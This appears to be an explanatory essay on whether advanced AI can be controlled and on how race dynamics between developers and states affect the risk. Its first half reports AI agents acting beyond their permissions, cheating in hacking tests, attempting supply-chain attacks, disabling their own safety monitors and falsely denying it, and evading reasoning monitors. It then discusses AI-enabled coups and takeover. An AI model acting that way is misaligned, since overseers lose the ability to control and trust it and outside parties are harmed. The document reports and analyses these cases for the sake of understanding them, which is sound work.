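METR's method shows how hard it is to supervise AI with AI. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, and the seven questions they agreed on with the company did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

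### When the rules were unclear

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident during a hacking test. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs, about 8%, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is more plausible here than at Hugging Face that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and according to OpenAI, the instructions listed some systems as off limits but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the lack of filters against hacking.

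But the unclear instructions can't explain all of it. Agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs. One of the cases Willison describes also involved deceiving the people who ran a software project, which confusion about what the job included would not explain.

### Whether newer models obey better

AISI has also measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests, where each task has clear rules. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

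| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The three OpenAI models show no clear trend. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance in samples of that size. Both Anthropic models cheated less than the OpenAI models, but Anthropic's later model, Mythos 5, took most of the actions in AISI's incident.

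The most worrying comparison comes from AISI, which reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, and every target was simulated. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task. The result therefore shows what the model may do when its filters are missing or fail, not what an ordinary customer would see. It may also partly reflect the model's ability, because a failed attempt doesn't count as a completed attack.

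In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, its new model generally broke fewer security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol.

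Both results could be right if Astra behaves better in ordinary work and worse in difficult hacking tasks. Suppose Sol's 73 flags came from the same number of tasks, each flag was a separate violation, and the AISI rates applied to company tasks that resembled AISI's simulation. Astra would then cause more violations in total than Sol if more than about one task in 320 were of that kind. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the violations are of different kinds and were measured in different ways, but it shows how a small number of hard tasks could outweigh a better record in ordinary work.

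It is also hard to extrapolate from a good record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A model that passes all 1,000 of its tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Longer tasks add to the problem. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on ExploitGym, the more likely they were to join the message board. Even if the risk per hour stayed constant, an agent with a 0.1% chance of going out of bounds in any hour would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-hour project. A company that used AI labour to outgrow its rivals would need agents that can work unattended for much longer than that.

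The damage from each violation has grown as well. OpenAI compares the July attack with its decade-old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Both systems pursued a score in a way their makers hadn't intended. If violations became half as common but each did ten times as much harm, the total harm would be five times as large.

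### Disobedience in ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from tests, in which models are scored and may detect this. In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in everyday work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). The cases included models concealing errors, making up information and using tools without permission, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026).

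The claim in that headline is weak evidence that a system has its own aims, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that demand their freedom. What a model does when it has something to gain is better evidence.

Two cases from October are harder to dismiss. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on the company's chat app and treated this as permission to switch off safety alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

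The first agent seems to have taken an instruction too literally. The second could have removed the monitor by mistake, but its false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Neither agent was taking a hacking test, although a habit from training may still have contributed. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was investigating whether the models had been overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

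No published case clearly shows a deployed system pursuing a long-term aim of its own against its owner's wishes. But a system that hid such an aim well would leave little evidence of it, and the October cases concern the tools people would use to find it.

### Whether people could still stop them

OpenAI failed to keep its agents on task in July, but once it understood what was happening, it could still shut them down. It stopped the test runs, locked away the research model and paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. When it published its account on August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

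The delay came mostly from staff, who had seen warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. OpenAI now tells staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July agents posted nearly 300 messages and files in an average half-hour, so they could still do a lot before that deadline. OpenAI eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases by itself, much as stock exchanges automatically halt trading.

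Ordinary safeguards might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. It also estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from OpenAI itself and benefit from hindsight, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can limit a capable system without first making it trustworthy.

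Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's safety overview says Astra-class models could evade these monitors in tests, largely when researchers instructed them to try. The company has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but the finding suggests monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

Developers can also decline to release a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is evidence that people at OpenAI still controlled its releases, but also that a more capable model can be harder to direct and that this costs its owner money.

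Other developers report better results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, rates the risk from misalignment as low. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and a low overall risk doesn't rule out occasional disobedience that does little harm.

AI may also help correct AI. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures in AI systems. If this works more widely, developers could repair faults much faster. Automated repair would help most with failures that someone has already identified. Before July, the leaders responsible for OpenAI's incident response had not understood that its agents were talking to one another, so they could not have asked anyone to fix the problem.

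## How the answer to one question changes the other

If OpenAI had had perfect control over its agents, they would not have attacked Hugging Face in July unless someone at OpenAI wanted them to. An obedient AI does what its owner wants, even when what the owner wants is bad. Doubts about control also affect the economic question, because a company or state gains less from building a system it may not be able to direct.

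### Rulers who no longer need people

People trying to seize a government have needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

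- A head of state or chief executive could replace soldiers and staff, who might refuse an order, with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve an army or a government. If those systems helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, which would give them better strategy, weapons and hacking than anyone who might oppose them.

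Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 3% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is about 5%. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, the chance that the other 10 all obey is about 74%.

Developers could restore some of this check by training AI to refuse such orders, as Anthropic tries to do with Claude. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, compare this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Because retraining could remove the refusal, no one should be able to retrain the AI alone. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most powerful capabilities.

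A coup by people could end in a takeover by AI. Once a would-be ruler had replaced his soldiers with machines, he would have nobody to send against the machines if they turned on him.

### Takeover by people or by AI

Better control of AI has a downside if it makes a coup easier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over and a 5% chance that a small group of people does. A new training method cuts the risk of AI takeover to 5% but raises the risk of human takeover to 8%. The total risk falls from 15% to 13%, but the method still does more harm than good if human takeover is more than about 1.7 times as bad as AI takeover.

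*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans towards the view that takeover by people would be worse than takeover by AI, though Davidson calls his argument a rough note. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely. Someone who seizes power is also likely to be worse than the average person. Such a person might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely of an AI, even one with strange aims, and might also make disastrous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid.

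However, an AI that seized power would probably be worse than the average AI too. Suppose people's values score 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, equally often, and AI systems' values score 1, 7 or 10. The average AI scores 6, compared with 5 for the average person. But if only people and AIs that score 4 or less would seize power, the human ruler scores 4 and the AI ruler scores 1. The AI ruler is worse because AI systems' values vary more. Davidson thinks this overstates the problem. An AI's willingness to seize power may depend more on whether it respects laws and other people's rights than on its long-term goals, so developers who failed to make it obedient could still have given it fairly good values.

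He is less sure about future systems, because developers may train them mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done. Such training could give an AI drives that lead it to fill the future with things people find worthless. OpenAI's July agents, which had learned to pursue scores, are closer to this worry than to his description of current models as honest and selfless.

A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that takeover by people was probably better in expectation than takeover by AI. One reason, which Davidson also gives, is that we know roughly what people like. Even a selfish ruler probably values happiness, friendship and games, while an AI's aims could be almost anything.

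### What winning is worth

Suppose a company could build a superintelligence. It gains 100 if it keeps control, loses 400 if it doesn't, and gets 0 if nobody builds one. If *p* is the chance that control holds, building is worth

100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400.

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8.

Now suppose that a rival will build one if the company doesn't, with the same chance of keeping control, and that the rival's success would cost the company 100. Staying out is then worth

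−100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 400.

Building is better than staying out by 200*p*, where *p* is the chance of control, so the company should build if *p* is above zero. With a 30% chance of control, it would expect to lose 250 by building and 310 by staying out.

The advantage of 200*p* shrinks as doubts about control grow. If Aguirre is right in *Control Inversion* that nobody could control a superintelligence for long, then *p* is close to zero, and the company should hardly care who builds it.

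The company also has less reason to hurry if the gains would spread. Suppose that *p* is 90%, and that the company can make sure it builds first by cutting corners. With the numbers above, staying out is worth −130, so hurrying is better if the chance of control stays above 54%. If instead most of the gains go to customers and other firms, so that the company gains 30 from its own success and 20 from its rival's, staying out is worth −22, and hurrying is better only if the chance of control stays above about 88%. Believing that the winner will dominate can therefore make loss of control more likely, even if the belief is false.

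### Two kinds of race

A company that hurries may still lose the race. The table shows what the company can expect if racing gives each side an equal chance of building advanced AI first but lowers the chance of control, from 90% to 70% in the first case and from 70% to 60% in the second.

| Who tries to build | Control fairly likely (90% or 70%) | Control more doubtful (70% or 60%) |
|---|---|---|
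| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the company | 50 | −50 |
| Only the rival | −130 | −190 |
| Both | −120 | −160 |

When control is fairly likely, the company does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each expects to lose 120, although each would get 0 if neither built. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, a promise not to build is hard to keep because each side gains by breaking it.

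When control is more doubtful, the company wants to build only if its rival does. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement to hold back, but each needs to believe the other will keep it. With these numbers, holding back is better if there is more than a 37.5% chance that the rival will too. The dividing line between the two dilemmas is the same 80% chance of control above which building alone becomes better than holding back.

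Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They don't estimate the chance of losing control. Instead, they start from the usual reason for racing, which is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They think this assumption implies three dangers:

- *War.* A rival that expected such a system to defeat its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before anyone finished it.
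- *Loss of control.* A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped. The rapid progress needed for such a decisive lead would also leave little time to develop controls.
- *Concentrated power.* The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over others.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can steal the research keep up and those who can't have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

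A government could still rationally race if it saw defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers that equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds, although this is a poor choice for humanity if defeat is much better than extinction.

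They propose an agreement that lets each country check whether the other is complying. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is above one in nine. They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. That seems less plausible now that the companies with the most advanced systems also sell them to millions of customers.

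Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Such arguments are most persuasive to governments that doubt they could keep control. A government that is 95% sure its engineers can keep control sees the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much safety a race leaves

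The table treats the effect of haste as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each team choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works if it wins. If the winning team's AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins the race, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing less safety.

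Three other numbers matter. The number of teams is *n*. *Enmity*, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, so skill matters more than cutting corners when *µ* is large.

If the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves, each settles on

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. To see why, suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s*, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains the team *es*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of success is now lower by *d*. The gain and the loss are equal when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives the formula.

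With *µ* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The race is safer when the teams are fewer and friendlier, so mergers and joint projects would help. But a merger also leaves fewer independent groups to stop a would-be ruler. A single project would be under no pressure from competitors to hurry, but if its leaders misused the AI, there would be no rival project to resist them.

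The race can become more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because teams that know they are close in capability take fewer safety precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

The model leaves out a lot, so its percentages are only illustrations. It assumes, for example, that every team weighs risks in the same way and that nobody can change course during the race.

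### Would a careful leader be safer?

People who work at leading AI companies often reply that if someone will build advanced AI anyway, it should be someone careful. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support. In its model, when every team's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and has safety level *s*. To win, the second team must lower its own safety to *s* − 0.3, so winning is worth *s* − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* is 0.3/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the leader's AI then has a 30% chance of working. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 would raise this to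 60%.

In the model, however, the leader is safe because of its lead, not its good character. A careful company with a rival close behind would have to cut corners or lose, and its decision to compete may start the race or speed it up. In the earlier example, suppose a careful company would have a 90% chance of keeping control and a careless rival 60%. Building is then worth 50 to the careful company, and leaving it to the rival is worth −220. But suppose the rival would never have built without a competitor, and the two end up in a race that each is equally likely to win, with a 70% chance of control whoever wins. Competing is then worth −120 to the careful company, compared with 0 if neither had built.

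In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy a responsible competitor to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He acknowledges that a leading company can influence others more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

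Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy leads competitors to copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for the added speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

### Obedient enough to sell

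Control may be good enough for business long before it is good enough for more dangerous uses. Suppose an AI fails once in 1,000 tasks. If it earns $5 for each insurance claim it processes, and each failure costs $500, its owner makes $4.50 a claim on average. If the same AI commanded troops, and any failure could lead it to turn on its commander, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 orders would be about 63%.

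An owner with only partial control of an advanced AI could become very rich but would need people to check the AI's most important decisions. Those people could also refuse to help the owner seize power. Partial control may therefore be fairly safe for everyone else, as long as the owner understands how limited that control is.

The need to check AI would also make economic dominance harder, because it would make wider use less rewarding and so weaken the loop between technology and deployment in RAND's model. In the simplified version with only the technology and deployment gaps, weakening each link by 30% would be enough to close the leader's lead.

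A company might build a superintelligence because it trusts the system too soon. Suppose that five companies could each build one, and that building is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control is above 80%. The true chance is 70%, but each company makes its own estimate and has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it above 80%. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one company builds. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The company that builds is likely to be the one that most overestimates its control.

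An AI that has handled ten million insurance claims well has had little opportunity to seize anything, so its record doesn't show what it would do with an army. Its owner might still mistakenly think the AI had earned a bigger role.

### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He rejected a complete halt because he thinks it would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed.

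The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators address the central problem in a trust dilemma because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

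But evaluators can also reveal how fast a company is moving, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing this makes rivals less careful. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR, which Anthropic had invited to look at its internal data. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

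On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay training its next major model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers this a substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

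Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The blogger still believes that something moved, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants American law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would end as the next one arrived, so the company could never use its newest model to help build a more capable one.

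A rule like that would affect the answers to both questions. It would give people more time to find faults in each model, and it would weaken the self-reinforcing progress behind most of the extreme leads in RAND's simulations. But companies could dispute what counts as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait. The rule would also do little about a foreign rival that ignored it. To address this, Amodei proposes continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety, although the restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate.

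OpenAI proposed a different limit hours after Anthropic announced its delay. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict both what someone could gain by controlling the system and what it could do uncontrolled, but someone would have to measure intelligence far above the human level.

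When competing companies agree to slow down, they can also protect their profits by jointly limiting what they produce. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

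### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document that asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems;
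- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and they aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

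These steps could help the companies trust one another's promises, as long as the auditors are free to report what they find. But they do nothing to slow a race, because a company can pass every audit and still build as fast as it likes.

The four layers also deal mainly with AI that does things its company didn't intend. They would help catch agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but they don't explicitly limit what a chief executive or a president may order an obedient AI to do.
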